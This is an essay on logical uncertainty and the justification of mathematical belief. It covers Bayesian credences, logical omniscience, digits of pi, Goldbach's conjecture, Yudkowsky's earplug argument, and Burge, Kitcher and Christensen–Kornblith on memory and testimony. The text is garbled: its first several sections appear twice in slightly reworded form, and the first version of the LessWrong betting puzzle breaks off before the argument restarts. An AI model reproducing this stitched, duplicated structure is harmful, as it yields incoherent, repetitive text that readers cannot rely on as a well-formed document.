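# Mathematical proof as evidence for an inductive agent, and what happens when the agent doubts its foundations

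## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone doing mathematics can know the axioms and still be unsure whether a given statement follows from them. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists study this uncertainty because the standard theory of rational belief, Bayesian probability, does not obviously account for it. The reasoner considered here is an inductive agent, a human or machine that holds beliefs in degrees and revises them based on what it observes, including the outputs of its own computations.

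*On Šnirel'man's constant* (Ramaré, 1995) proves in 62 pages that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Suppose someone rewrites the proof in full formal detail, and a program checks it and reports no error. An agent that reads this report has still not compared the theorem with the even numbers themselves. How sure it should be that the theorem is true depends on how far it can trust the long formal text, the program's report, the axioms, and its own habits of inference.

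### Credences and formal systems

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An agent that is 80% confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. Probabilism is the norm that credences at any one time obey the laws of probability. Conditionalization is the norm for change: on receiving evidence, the agent drops to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes, then rescales the others so that they again sum to 1. Together they yield Bayes' rule, in which Cr(H | E) is the credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E:

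Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

The philosopher David Corfield gave a mathematical example in the comments on Yuan's (2016) blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and has credence 0.5 that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A right formula must pass this test, and Corfield supposes a credence of 0.1 that the formula is wrong and passes anyway. The prior credence that it would pass was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so credence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

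That looks harmless, yet strict probability theory forbids it. Seeing why takes a little vocabulary from logic.

A formal system consists of a precise language, some starting formulas (the axioms) and rules for obtaining new formulas from old ones. A derivation is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for the natural numbers, includes the axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), where S means "the next number after". Putting S0 for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). By the first axiom, S0 + 0 = S0, so S0 + S0 = SS0, or 1 + 1 = 2. PA also includes mathematical induction, which states that if something is true of 0, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a given number, then it is true of every natural number. ZFC is the standard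 system of set theory, in which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. One of its axioms is that for any two sets there is a set with exactly those two as members.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, arithmetic on a clock with two hours is consistent, but it is unsound as a theory of the natural numbers because it proves that 1 + 1 = 0.

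### Logical omniscience

In probability theory, an agent spreads its credence over a set of possibilities. A logical truth holds in all of them, so it gets credence 1. Yuan explains that equivalent statements must receive equal probability, and that given the axioms of PA, every theorem of PA is equivalent to a trivial truth. An agent certain of the axioms must therefore give every theorem credence 1, even before anyone has looked for a proof. This assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

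An argument about betting leads to the same conclusion. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber defined credences as coherent when no series of bets made in accordance with them would lose in every possible state of the world. A bet against a theorem loses in every possible state of the world, so a coherent agent seems bound to be certain of all theorems. *Logical Induction* (2016), a technical paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, traces this observation back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

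In Corfield's example, the omniscient agent has nothing to update on, because it is provable that the formula passes the test and the agent gave that credence 1 from the start. The blog essay *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) generalizes the point. If a conjecture follows from the axioms, its probability is already 1. If the axioms leave it open, its probability can lie between 0 and 1, but new theorems cannot change it, because conditioning on something of probability 1 has no effect. Either way the Bayesian agent "has no need to do math". The essay treats this as a reason not to assign probabilities to conjectures. Corfield (2001) holds instead that a Bayesian account of mathematical reasoning has to give up logical omniscience. The essay fairly objects that he never specifies what formalism should replace the standard one, but 0.83 can still be a reasonable response to the friend's remark without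 such a formalism.

Under standard probability theory, a coherent agent can still be uncertain about some mathematics. Gödel proved that PA, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency, so an agent that is certain of PA's axioms can coherently give credence below 1 to PA's consistency. However, it must give credence 1 to the correct value of every digit of pi. Most mathematicians would instead be quite sure that PA is consistent and quite unsure about a digit they have not computed.

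### A distant digit of pi

Yuan asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, which nobody has the computing power to find. A sensible person gives each of the ten candidates a credence of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are equally frequent in the long run. A coherent agent would have to give credence 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. Similarly, before trying any division, a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, which is roughly one in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

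Faster computers would not close the gap. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, points out that no computable distribution can assign probabilities consistently with a sufficiently rich theory. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities for PA to any desired precision. It would give every provable sentence 1 and every refutable sentence 0, so we could tell provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether the probability was above one half. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all such sentences.

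Some Bayesians have weakened the norm. In one version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent may have no credence at all in a logical truth, but any credence it does have must be 1. The agent may therefore have no credence about the digit of pi, but it may not assign each possibility one in ten, which is little help if it has to decide whether to take a bet. Other Bayesians keep the full demand as an ideal to strive for, much as one might hold that there ought to be no war. But an agent trying to approach the ideal doesn't know which of its ten credences, one for each possible digit, to raise. Garber also objects to the double standard for logical and empirical ignorance, arguing that not knowing the least prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

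Allowing credences between 0 and 1 for mathematical claims creates its own puzzles, including one in LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*. Either the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is odd or the claim that it is even is false. Call the false one Q. The agent doesn't know which claim is false, so it gives Q a credence of 0.5. A mathematical falsehood implies everything, so Q implies that the agent will win a billion dollars if it bets. The bet therefore seems to be worth at least 500 million dollars. I think most readers would agree that the way out is to ask how the agent could know that Q implies this.

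## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Anyone who does mathematics can know the axioms and still be unsure whether a given statement follows from them. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists study this uncertainty because Bayesian probability, the standard theory of rational belief, has no obvious way to represent it. The reasoner considered here is an inductive agent, a human or machine that holds beliefs in degrees and revises them based on what it observes, including the outputs of its own computations.

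Olivier Ramaré's 62-page paper *On Šnirel'man's constant* (1995) proves that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Suppose someone rewrites the proof in full formal detail, a program checks it, and an agent sees the program's report that it found no error. The agent's confidence in the theorem then rests on a long text, the program's verdict on that text, some axioms, and its own habits of inference, so it may have reason to be less than completely sure that the theorem is true.

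### Credences and formal systems

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An agent that is 80% confident of rain has credence 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. Probabilism is the norm that credences at any one time obey the laws of probability. Conditionalization is the norm for change: on receiving evidence, the agent drops to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes, then rescales the others so that they again sum to 1. Together they yield Bayes' rule, in which Cr(H | E) is the credence in a hypothesis H given evidence E:

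Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) is a blog post that introduced the subject to mathematicians. In the comments, the philosopher David Corfield worked through a mathematical example. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and has credence 0.5 that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A right formula must pass this test, and Corfield supposes a credence of 0.1 that the formula is wrong but passes anyway. The credence that it would pass was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so learning that it does pass raises the credence that the formula is right to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

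That looks harmless, yet strict probability theory forbids it. Seeing why takes a little vocabulary from logic.

A formal system consists of a precise language, some starting formulas (the axioms) and rules for obtaining new formulas from old ones. A derivation is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for the natural numbers, has among its axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), where S means "the next number after". Substituting S0 for x and 0 for y in the second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). By the first axiom, S0 + 0 = S0, so S0 + S0 = SS0, or 1 + 1 = 2. PA also includes mathematical induction, which says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of all numbers. ZFC is the standard system of set theory, in which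 mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. Its axioms imply, for example, that for any two sets there is a set with exactly those two as members.

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, arithmetic on a two-hour clock is consistent, but it is unsound as a theory of the natural numbers because it proves that 1 + 1 = 0.

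### Logical omniscience

Probability theory distributes credence over a set of possibilities. A logical truth holds in all of them, so it has credence 1. Yuan explains that equivalent statements must receive equal probability, and that given the axioms of PA, every theorem of PA is equivalent to a trivial truth. An agent that is certain of the axioms must therefore give every theorem credence 1, even before anyone has looked for a proof. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this built-in assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

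A betting argument leads to the same conclusion. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber defined credences as coherent when no series of bets based on them would lose in every possible state of the world. A bet against a theorem loses in every such state, so a coherent agent seemingly must be certain of all theorems. *Logical Induction* (2016), a technical paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, traces this observation back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

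In Corfield's example, then, an omniscient agent has nothing to update on. It is provable that the formula passes the test, so the agent gave this credence 1 at the outset. The blog essay *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) generalizes the point. If a conjecture follows from the axioms, its probability is already 1. If the axioms leave it open, its probability can lie between 0 and 1, but new theorems cannot change it, because conditioning on something of probability 1 has no effect. Either way the Bayesian agent "has no need to do math". The essay treats this as a reason not to apply probability to conjectures, whereas Corfield (2001) had argued that a Bayesian account of mathematical reasoning has to give up logical omniscience. The essay fairly objects that he never specifies what formalism should replace the standard one, but that gap does not make 0.83 an unreasonable response to the friend's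 remark.

Under standard probability, a coherent agent can still be uncertain about some mathematical statements. Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic (PA), if consistent, does not prove its own consistency, so an agent that is certain of PA's axioms can coherently give PA's consistency a credence below 1. But it must give credence 1 to the correct value of every digit of pi, because PA proves each one. Most mathematicians would instead be quite sure that PA is consistent and quite unsure about a digit they have not computed.

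### A distant digit of pi

Nobody has the computing power to find the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. A sensible person gives each of the ten candidates a credence of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are equally frequent in the long run. A coherent agent, by contrast, would have to give 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. Similarly, someone who hasn't yet tried dividing a large number N can reasonably give a credence of 1/ln N that it is prime, which is roughly one in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

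No computable distribution can assign probabilities consistently with a sufficiently rich theory, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, so faster computers would not close the gap. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities for PA to any desired precision. It would give every provable sentence probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so a rough estimate of each probability would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all provable and refutable sentences.

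Some Bayesians have weakened the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version in which an agent may have no credence at all in a logical truth, but any credence it does have must be 1. So the agent may decline to answer a question about the digit of pi, but may not answer "one in ten". This is little help to someone who has to decide whether to take a bet. Other Bayesians keep the full demand as an ideal to strive for, but to approach the ideal, an agent has to know which of the ten credences to raise, which it does not know. Garber also objects to the double standard, arguing that it should be no more irrational not to know the least prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

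Simply allowing intermediate credences creates its own puzzles, such as one in LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit is either odd or even; let Q be whichever of the two claims is false. The agent gives Q a credence of 0.5. Anything follows from a logical falsehood, so Q implies that the agent will win a billion dollars by betting, and the bet seems to be worth at least 500 million. The argument fails because the agent would need a refutation of Q to know that Q implies this, and with a refutation it would no longer give Q a credence of 0.5. A workable theory therefore has to let the agent be ignorant of implications as well as facts. The logical inductor in *Logical Induction* does this by meeting a weaker standard than coherence, which is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited gains against it at limited risk.

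The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that credences in impossible things describe this kind of uncertainty at all. When he overlooks that a chess move allows an easy checkmate, he can find no impossible position that he was taking seriously, and he concludes that he had the information but failed to access it. That seems right about the checkmate, but it fits the digit of pi less well, because the agent doesn't already have the answer stored anywhere.

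### Goldbach's conjecture and the six primes

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but Euler considered it "an entirely certain theorem" (quoted in PrimePages' *Goldbach's conjecture*), and Gowers (2023) describes present-day mathematicians as extremely confident of it. Part of that confidence comes from computer searches, which by 1997 had covered every even number up to 10¹⁴, according to the web page *FAMOUS CONJECTURES*.

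Ramaré's theorem states that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Goldbach's conjecture implies the theorem, because it says that two primes are enough for every even number above 2. By Bayes' rule, learning the theorem therefore divides the agent's credence in Goldbach by its earlier credence in the theorem. If those credences were 0.90 and 0.95, its credence in Goldbach rises to about 0.947. If the agent was already 0.999 sure of the theorem, its credence in Goldbach rises only to about 0.901. The smaller shift is more realistic, because few people who doubted Goldbach can have expected an even number to need seven or more primes.

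An agent might also consider the history of the proven bound on how many primes are needed to sum to any even number. PrimePages' *Schnirelmann's constant* records its fall from 800,000 to 27 by 1976, then to 19 in 1983 and to Ramaré's six. This fall reflects improvements in number theorists' methods and would have looked much the same if some enormous even number needed four primes, so it is weak evidence that two are always enough.

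### Two senses of "empirical evidence"

In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity entails a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury, for which astronomers had had the data for at least fifty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his confidence in the theory rightly increased even though he had made no new observation of the sky. Garber attributes this increase to the discovery of a logical relation between the theory and the old data. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) credit their colleague Savage with the general challenge of representing uncertainty so that one can learn from "mere thinking and/or computing".

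So "empirical evidence" can mean two things. Outside evidence consists of observations of the world, such as the position of Mercury. Computational evidence consists of the observed results of the agent's own computations, such as the last line of a calculation or a program's report that a derivation is correct. Both reach the agent through physical events. But if Mercury had moved differently, the world would have been different, whereas if the program had given a different verdict on the same derivation, one of the two verdicts would have been a mistake.

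Many disputes about proof confuse a mathematical fact with the agent's evidence for it. An agent can depend on computational evidence for every theorem it believes without any theorem being a fact about the physical world. So one side is wrong to infer that arithmetic itself depends on how the world happens to be, just because the agent learns the verdict on a proof only by observation. A theorem can also be necessarily true while the agent's evidence for it is a program with a bug. The other side overlooks this when it argues that a proof should leave the agent certain because no experiment could refute 1 + 1 = 2.

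### Four things an agent can doubt

An agent that is uncertain about the six-prime theorem may doubt the derivation, the checker, the axioms, or its own rules for inference and updating.

Let a = b. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b², which factors as (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b from both sides gives a + b = b, so 2 = 1. People who see this argument look for the bad step rather than doubt arithmetic. The bad step is the cancellation, because a − b is zero, and a checker that rejects it becomes more credible.

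A checker is whatever judges whether a derivation is correct: a person, a program with its hardware, or the agent's own reasoning. Suppose the agent learns that its program accepts any file of more than a million lines without reading to the end. The program's acceptance of such a file is then almost no evidence that the derivation is correct. The derivation may still have no errors, and another program could confirm this.

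The axioms of ZFC imply the Banach–Tarski theorem, according to which a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the size of the original. The proof has no known gap. Someone who finds the conclusion unbelievable can accept every step and still doubt ZFC's axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. PA does not contain that axiom, so they can doubt it without doubting PA.

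An agent can also doubt the rules of logic that a proof uses. For example, a short proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Either √2 to the power √2 is rational, which gives an example, or it is irrational, and raising it to the power √2 gives 2. Intuitionists accept an existence claim only when someone can produce the object, so they reject the assumption that one of these two cases must hold. They find no mistake in the text and accept the axioms for addition and multiplication.

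An agent can doubt its rules for updating credences without having any reason to doubt a theorem, as the Sleeping Beauty problem shows. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with a drug to erase any memory of the earlier waking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute over what credence she should have in heads when she wakes. David Lewis applied conditionalization, found that she had no new evidence, and answered 1/2. Adam Elga gave the three possible wakings equal credence and answered 1/3, which puts conditionalization itself in question.

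Different evidence bears on each of these doubts. If another program accepts the derivation of the six-prime theorem, the agent has reason to trust both the derivation and its original checker more. Agreement from a thousand further programs would not support the axioms, because they all assume the axioms. It also would not help the agent decide whether conditionalization is the right way to respond to the programs' results.

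## Whether belief in arithmetic rests on experience

A second program can restore or destroy an agent's trust in a long derivation, but it is harder to say what could shake its belief that 2 + 2 = 4. If nothing could, the agent would have at least one belief that does not depend on evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues in *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* that evidence could shake it. A reader, Cihan Baran, had told him that he could not conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, and that perhaps for this reason his belief in it was unconditional. Yudkowsky cannot conceive of one either, but he finds it easy to describe a situation that would convince him that 2 + 2 = 3.

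### The earplug argument

His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. A belief is a state of someone's brain, and something caused the brain to be in that state.
2. Unless those causes connect the belief with the fact, the belief can be correct only by coincidence.
3. The causes of the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 were physical observation, mental visualization and agreement with other people.
4. The same kinds of evidence could point to 3, and would then produce the belief that 2 + 2 = 3.

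He writes that "unconditional facts are not the same as unconditional beliefs." He concludes that the belief depends on evidence, even though the fact does not depend on anything.

In his example, he gets up one morning, puts two earplugs next to two others, and sees three, although none has appeared or disappeared. When he pictures two marks and two more, he gets three, and to get four he would have to add a mark from nowhere. Taking two imagined marks from three leaves two, and taking two from four leaves three. A pocket calculator, Google and his copy of Orwell's *1984* all give 2 + 2 = 3, and the only contrary evidence is his memory.

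He would then wonder why he remembers 2 + 2 = 4. One explanation is a neurological fault that raised every sum in his memory by one. Another is that someone tampered with his memory, either through hypnosis or because he lives in a computer simulation. Even if he suspected tampering, he would think it more likely that someone had altered his memory of arithmetic than that 2 + 2 really was 4. He adds that he would be very confused.

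Yudkowsky does not discuss the possibility that his present perception and reasoning are faulty. Such a fault could make him see three earplugs, picture three marks and misread the calculator, so it explains the morning's events as well as a faulty memory does. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable on two hypotheses leaves their relative credences unchanged, so he should favor whichever hypothesis he found more credible the night before. He knew then that dreams and strokes can disrupt reasoning, and he had almost no credence in 2 + 2 = 3. It seems he should conclude that his present perception and reasoning are faulty and keep believing that 2 + 2 = 4.

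But the same caution would be a mistake for someone whose memory really had gone wrong. Suppose a woman wakes up after a head injury remembering that 2 + 2 = 5. She counts four earplugs, pictures four marks, and everyone she asks says four. She should change her mind, but she never could if she had given that belief a credence of 1, because conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1. Her case supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than his own example does, because the three kinds of evidence lead her to the truth.

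### Changing the meaning of the words

Joining two fences of two posts each at a shared post makes a fence with three posts. A builder who records this as "2 + 2 = 3" is right, but is using "+" for an operation that gives one less than the ordinary sum. Yudkowsky sets such redefinitions aside, because anyone who makes one is no longer talking about 2, 4, = or +.

However, his example is hard to distinguish from a redefinition. Everything he pictures is true of fences when joined stretches share a post. Two two-post stretches make a three-post fence, and a two-post stretch and a three-post stretch make a four-post fence. The neurological fault he imagines, in which every remembered sum is one too high, fits the same rule. If all the calculators and books in some country followed that rule, a visitor would naturally conclude that people there used "+" for something other than addition.

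The objection does not fully answer the earplug example, because the person in it expects to find three objects on the table and does not merely call them "three". The objection is also weaker for harder mathematics. Someone who multiplies 57 by 68 and gets 3,866 instead of 3,876 has made a mistake, but still means the same thing by multiplication as everyone else. The same is true of an agent that wrongly accepts a long proof. So even if nobody can sincerely believe that 2 + 2 = 3 without meaning something different by the symbols, an agent can still be wrong about the six-prime theorem.

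### Causes and justifications

Premise 3 is about what causes the belief, and a cause need not be a justification. *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?*, a philosophy paper on long proofs, quotes Philip Kitcher on how a belief's cause can differ from its justification. Suppose someone has good reason to believe that it is Tuesday, and that if it is Tuesday the library is open. She believes that the library is open, but only because her horoscope said so. An obvious argument from her other beliefs would support this one, but the horoscope caused it, and the horoscope does not justify it.

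A cause can also help someone reach a justified belief without being part of the justification. David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith give a test for this in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997). Someone looks at a diagram, sees how to prove the Pythagorean theorem, and later learns that she hallucinated the diagram. She is still justified in believing the theorem, because she still understands the proof. By contrast, if Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben later learns that he hallucinated her remark, he loses his reason to believe the sign is there.

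The same test applies to arithmetic. An adult who learned 2 + 2 = 4 from earplugs, and now hears that the earplugs were a hallucination, can derive the sum in a few steps and has no reason to give it up. But someone who got 3,876 from a calculator loses their reason to believe that answer if they hallucinated the calculator. Likewise, an agent that believes the six-prime theorem because a program accepted a formal proof loses its reason to believe it if there was no program. Observation is therefore part of the justification for the results that most need a checker, though it may only have caused the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

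Premise 2 also needs care, because it is not obvious how a belief could be connected with a mathematical fact. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, points out that the number 53 does not act on our senses. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that knowing something requires a causal connection with the fact, but he limited his theory to empirical facts. We also cannot ask what a person would have believed if 2 + 2 had not been 4, because it could not have been anything else, but we can ask how they answer other questions. A brain that answers 4 to 2 + 2, 5 to 2 + 3 and 7 to 3 + 4 evidently has a process that follows the sums, and that is probably the most premise 2 can require.

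### Evidence that could overturn a belief

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem, then learns that someone put a drug in her coffee that makes people accept bad proofs. She should become less confident in the theorem, but her proof had no premise about coffee, and the absence of a drug was never her reason for believing the theorem. Similarly, even if an experience with earplugs could make someone give up 2 + 2 = 4, their current belief in it need not be based on such experiences.

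Whether this preserves the idea that arithmetic is independent of experience depends on how independence is defined. Philosophers call a justification a priori if it does not depend on experience, and a posteriori or empirical if it does. Some hold that an a priori justification must also be immune to any evidence from experience. By that standard, the drugged coffee shows that the mathematician's justification was not a priori. The philosopher Tyler Burge uses a weaker definition, under which a justification is a priori if relying on particular sense experiences adds nothing to its force. Christensen and Kornblith note that a justification can meet this definition and still be fallible.

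An inductive agent can set a credence without first settling the definition. The mathematician should be less sure of her theorem after hearing about the drug, whichever definition she prefers. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that a belief in arithmetic should remain open to evidence, but it does not establish the stronger claim that observation justifies the belief.

### Arithmetic as a generalization from experience

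The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill made the stronger claim that even the definition "three is two and one" contains a matter of fact, and so needs evidence. Three pebbles in one heap look different from two pebbles in one place and one in another, and we know from early and constant experience that we can rearrange either into the other. He held that the science of number consists of such generalizations and their consequences, together with two axioms that are also generalizations: the sums of equals are equal, and the differences of equals are equal.

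Mill also thought that applied arithmetic assumes that all the units are equal, which can be false. For example, a troy pound and an avoirdupois pound have different weights, so together they do not make two pounds of either kind. We can ignore the assumption only when we are just counting things, as in a census.

This gives Mill a reply to a familiar kind of counterexample. Nobody concludes that 1 + 1 = 1 when two drops of water merge, and Mill can say that the drops did not remain separate units. But the reply makes it unclear what observation could count against a sum. If someone puts two earplugs next to two others and finds three, they will look for a missing one because they already believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky's example avoids this problem only by stipulating that no earplug disappeared. To establish that, he would have to watch each earplug without relying on the sum.

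The logician Gottlob Frege objected that numbers are poorly suited to induction. *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that he contrasted position in the number series with position in space. Places in space are much alike, so what happens in one is a guide to what happens in another. But numbers differ in ways that matter. For example, three and six are triangular numbers, four and nine are squares, and eight is a cube. An agent that has checked a thousand small sums therefore needs some reason to expect large ones to follow the same pattern. Mill's general axioms would supply one, but Mill then has to explain how experience supports those axioms for collections larger than anyone has counted.

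### Arithmetic as part of science

The twentieth-century philosopher W. V. Quine held that observations test our beliefs together, a view known as holism, so he did not look for a separate observation to support each sum. An astronomer who predicts a planet's position uses a theory of gravity, some measurements and a good deal of mathematics. If the planet turns up somewhere else, something among these is wrong, but the observation alone does not show what. In *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, Putnam attributes to Quine the thesis that no truth is absolutely a priori and, as his title indicates, disagrees with it.

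Holism explains why arithmetic can seem immune to evidence without being so. When Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, Einstein replaced the theory of gravity, and nobody proposed changing arithmetic. Changing arithmetic to fix one orbit would have upset nearly every other calculation in science.

Paseau describes a positive argument that grew out of the work of Quine and Putnam. Our best scientific theories use mathematics successfully and cannot do without it, so any reason to believe the theories is also a reason to believe the mathematics. Paseau observes that this support is indirect, because it passes through large parts of science, and that it would be better to have more direct evidence as well. The support is especially indirect for 2 + 2 = 4, since children are surer of that than of any physical theory and don't need to learn physics to become sure of it. A follower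 of Quine can answer that everyday counting, as when children share out sweets or count their fingers, is part of what gets tested. This answer is reasonable, but it brings the position back toward Mill's.

### Knowledge that does not depend on experience

Kant argued that arithmetic cannot come from observation, because experience can teach us that something is true but not that it must be true, and 2 + 2 = 4 seems to be true necessarily. This is a good objection to treating the sum as just another generalization about pebbles. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who accepts that the fact is necessary and says only that evidence convinced him of it.

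Imre Lakatos used the name "Euclidean programme" for a traditional account of how we know necessary truths. On this account, reason recognizes the axioms as true, and we know the theorems by proving them from the axioms. Paseau considers the account untenable for set theory, because few people still regard all its axioms as self-evident, but he thinks arithmetic comes much closer to fitting it.

Bertrand Russell thought that simple sums are more evident than any axioms from which we might derive them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the axioms of set theory does not make anyone more confident in the sum, but it is some reason to trust the axioms. If Russell is right, something other than the short derivation from Peano's axioms first justifies belief in 2 + 2 = 4. The belief could still be a priori, because someone may find the sum evident simply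 by thinking about it, but the derivation is not enough to show that it is.

### Memory in long proofs

Descartes compared a long deduction to a chain. We can know that the last link connects with the first even though we cannot see all the links at once and only remember having gone through them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm concluded that someone who relies on memory in this way is using contingent premises about what they remember. He wrote that they may have "demonstrative knowledge" in a broad sense, but not an a priori demonstration.

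Burge (1993) disagrees in *Content Preservation*. He thinks that knowledge gained through a long deduction can be a priori, even if it is not certain. On his view, memory preserves the earlier lines of a proof for later use, but it does not add premises about itself. All reasoning takes time and therefore uses memory. If using memory meant relying on a premise about memory, even the shortest argument would need such a premise, and Burge finds this unacceptable. Similarly, he thinks we may have to see an axiom written down to think of it, but our reason to accept it comes from understanding it.

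*Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* traces the disagreement to what having a justification requires. Suppose a person must be able to produce an argument that starts from things they are directly justified in believing and in which each step is obvious. Someone who has just finished a very long proof cannot do this, because they have lost track of the early steps. They could say that the axioms imply the theorem, but that is not obvious without the proof. Or they could say that they seem to remember deducing it, but that is a claim about their own past. Chisholm is right under this requirement, but the paper calls his victory pyrrhic because the same requirement leaves people without justification for most of what they believe.

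According to a review of Burge's essay collection *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguishes justification, which requires reasons a person can cite, from entitlement, which a person can have without being able to cite any. On this view, a mathematician at line 4,000 of her proof can be entitled to rely on line 40 without first arguing that her memory is good.

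Christensen and Kornblith raise a difficulty for this. In their example, Annie remembers the Pythagorean theorem but has forgotten whether she proved it or took someone's word for it. If remembering it gives her an a priori justification, then remembering that George Washington was president gives her one too. If the justification's status depends instead on how she first learned the theorem, then two people with exactly the same memories, reasons and abilities can differ in whether their justification is a priori, because one of them worked through a proof twenty years ago. They concede that some philosophers will accept this second result.

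They also argue that people reconstruct what they remember with the help of their other beliefs, including beliefs based on experience. In their example, Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Sophie retains this belief because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course, and Sam because it fits with a crackpot's book. The authors judge that only Sophie's belief is justified, so whether a remembered belief is justified depends partly on the beliefs that help preserve it. They do not claim that this holds for every remembered piece of mathematics, but this account of memory is plausible for people. It would not apply to a program that stores each line of a proof exactly and reads it back, though Annie's problem would still arise if the program kept the theorem and deleted the proof.

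An inductive agent must also decide how much a long proof should raise its credence. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) summarizes Burge as holding that the justifying force of a remembered belief is independent of how reliable memory is. An agent cannot ignore that reliability when it sets its credence. If its memory corrupts one line in a thousand, it should be less sure of a thousand-line proof than of a ten-line one, even if Burge is right that both can give a priori knowledge.

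### Taking other people's word for it

Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have never read Andrew Wiles's proof. Paseau is one of them, and believes the theorem because reliable sources told him it had been proved. He points out that most mathematical justification, and even most mathematical knowledge, is testimonial in this way. Such justification is not deductive, because nobody has proved that the sources are reliable. Assessing Wiles's reliability would mean comparing what he has said about mathematics with the mathematical facts, and what he has said is an empirical matter. Wiles's original 1993 proof did contain a flaw, which he and Richard Taylor repaired in 1995.

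Paseau says everyone agrees that most people know theorems through testimony, which considerably narrows what a defender of a priori mathematics can claim. The person who proved a theorem may have known it a priori, but almost everyone else learned it from a book, a teacher or a website. Even experts rely on testimony to some extent, because when they judge how well the evidence supports a claim, they also consider what other mathematicians think of it.

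Burge even claims that testimony can provide an a priori justification. He compares hearing someone with remembering: perception passes a claim from one mind to another much as memory passes it from one time to another. This is compatible with Paseau's point, since a justification can be a priori without being a proof. But the comparison is hard to accept. Christensen and Kornblith ask how Ben's learning the time from Mary differs from his learning it from a clock. In both cases he perceives a conventional sign for three o'clock and believes it without conscious inference, and if he had heard or seen "four" he would have no reason to believe "three". If Mary's report gives him an a priori justification, so does the clock, and perhaps so does a biologist's electron microscope. *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2007) also rejects the analogy between testimony and memory, but revises Burge's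 theory rather than abandoning it.

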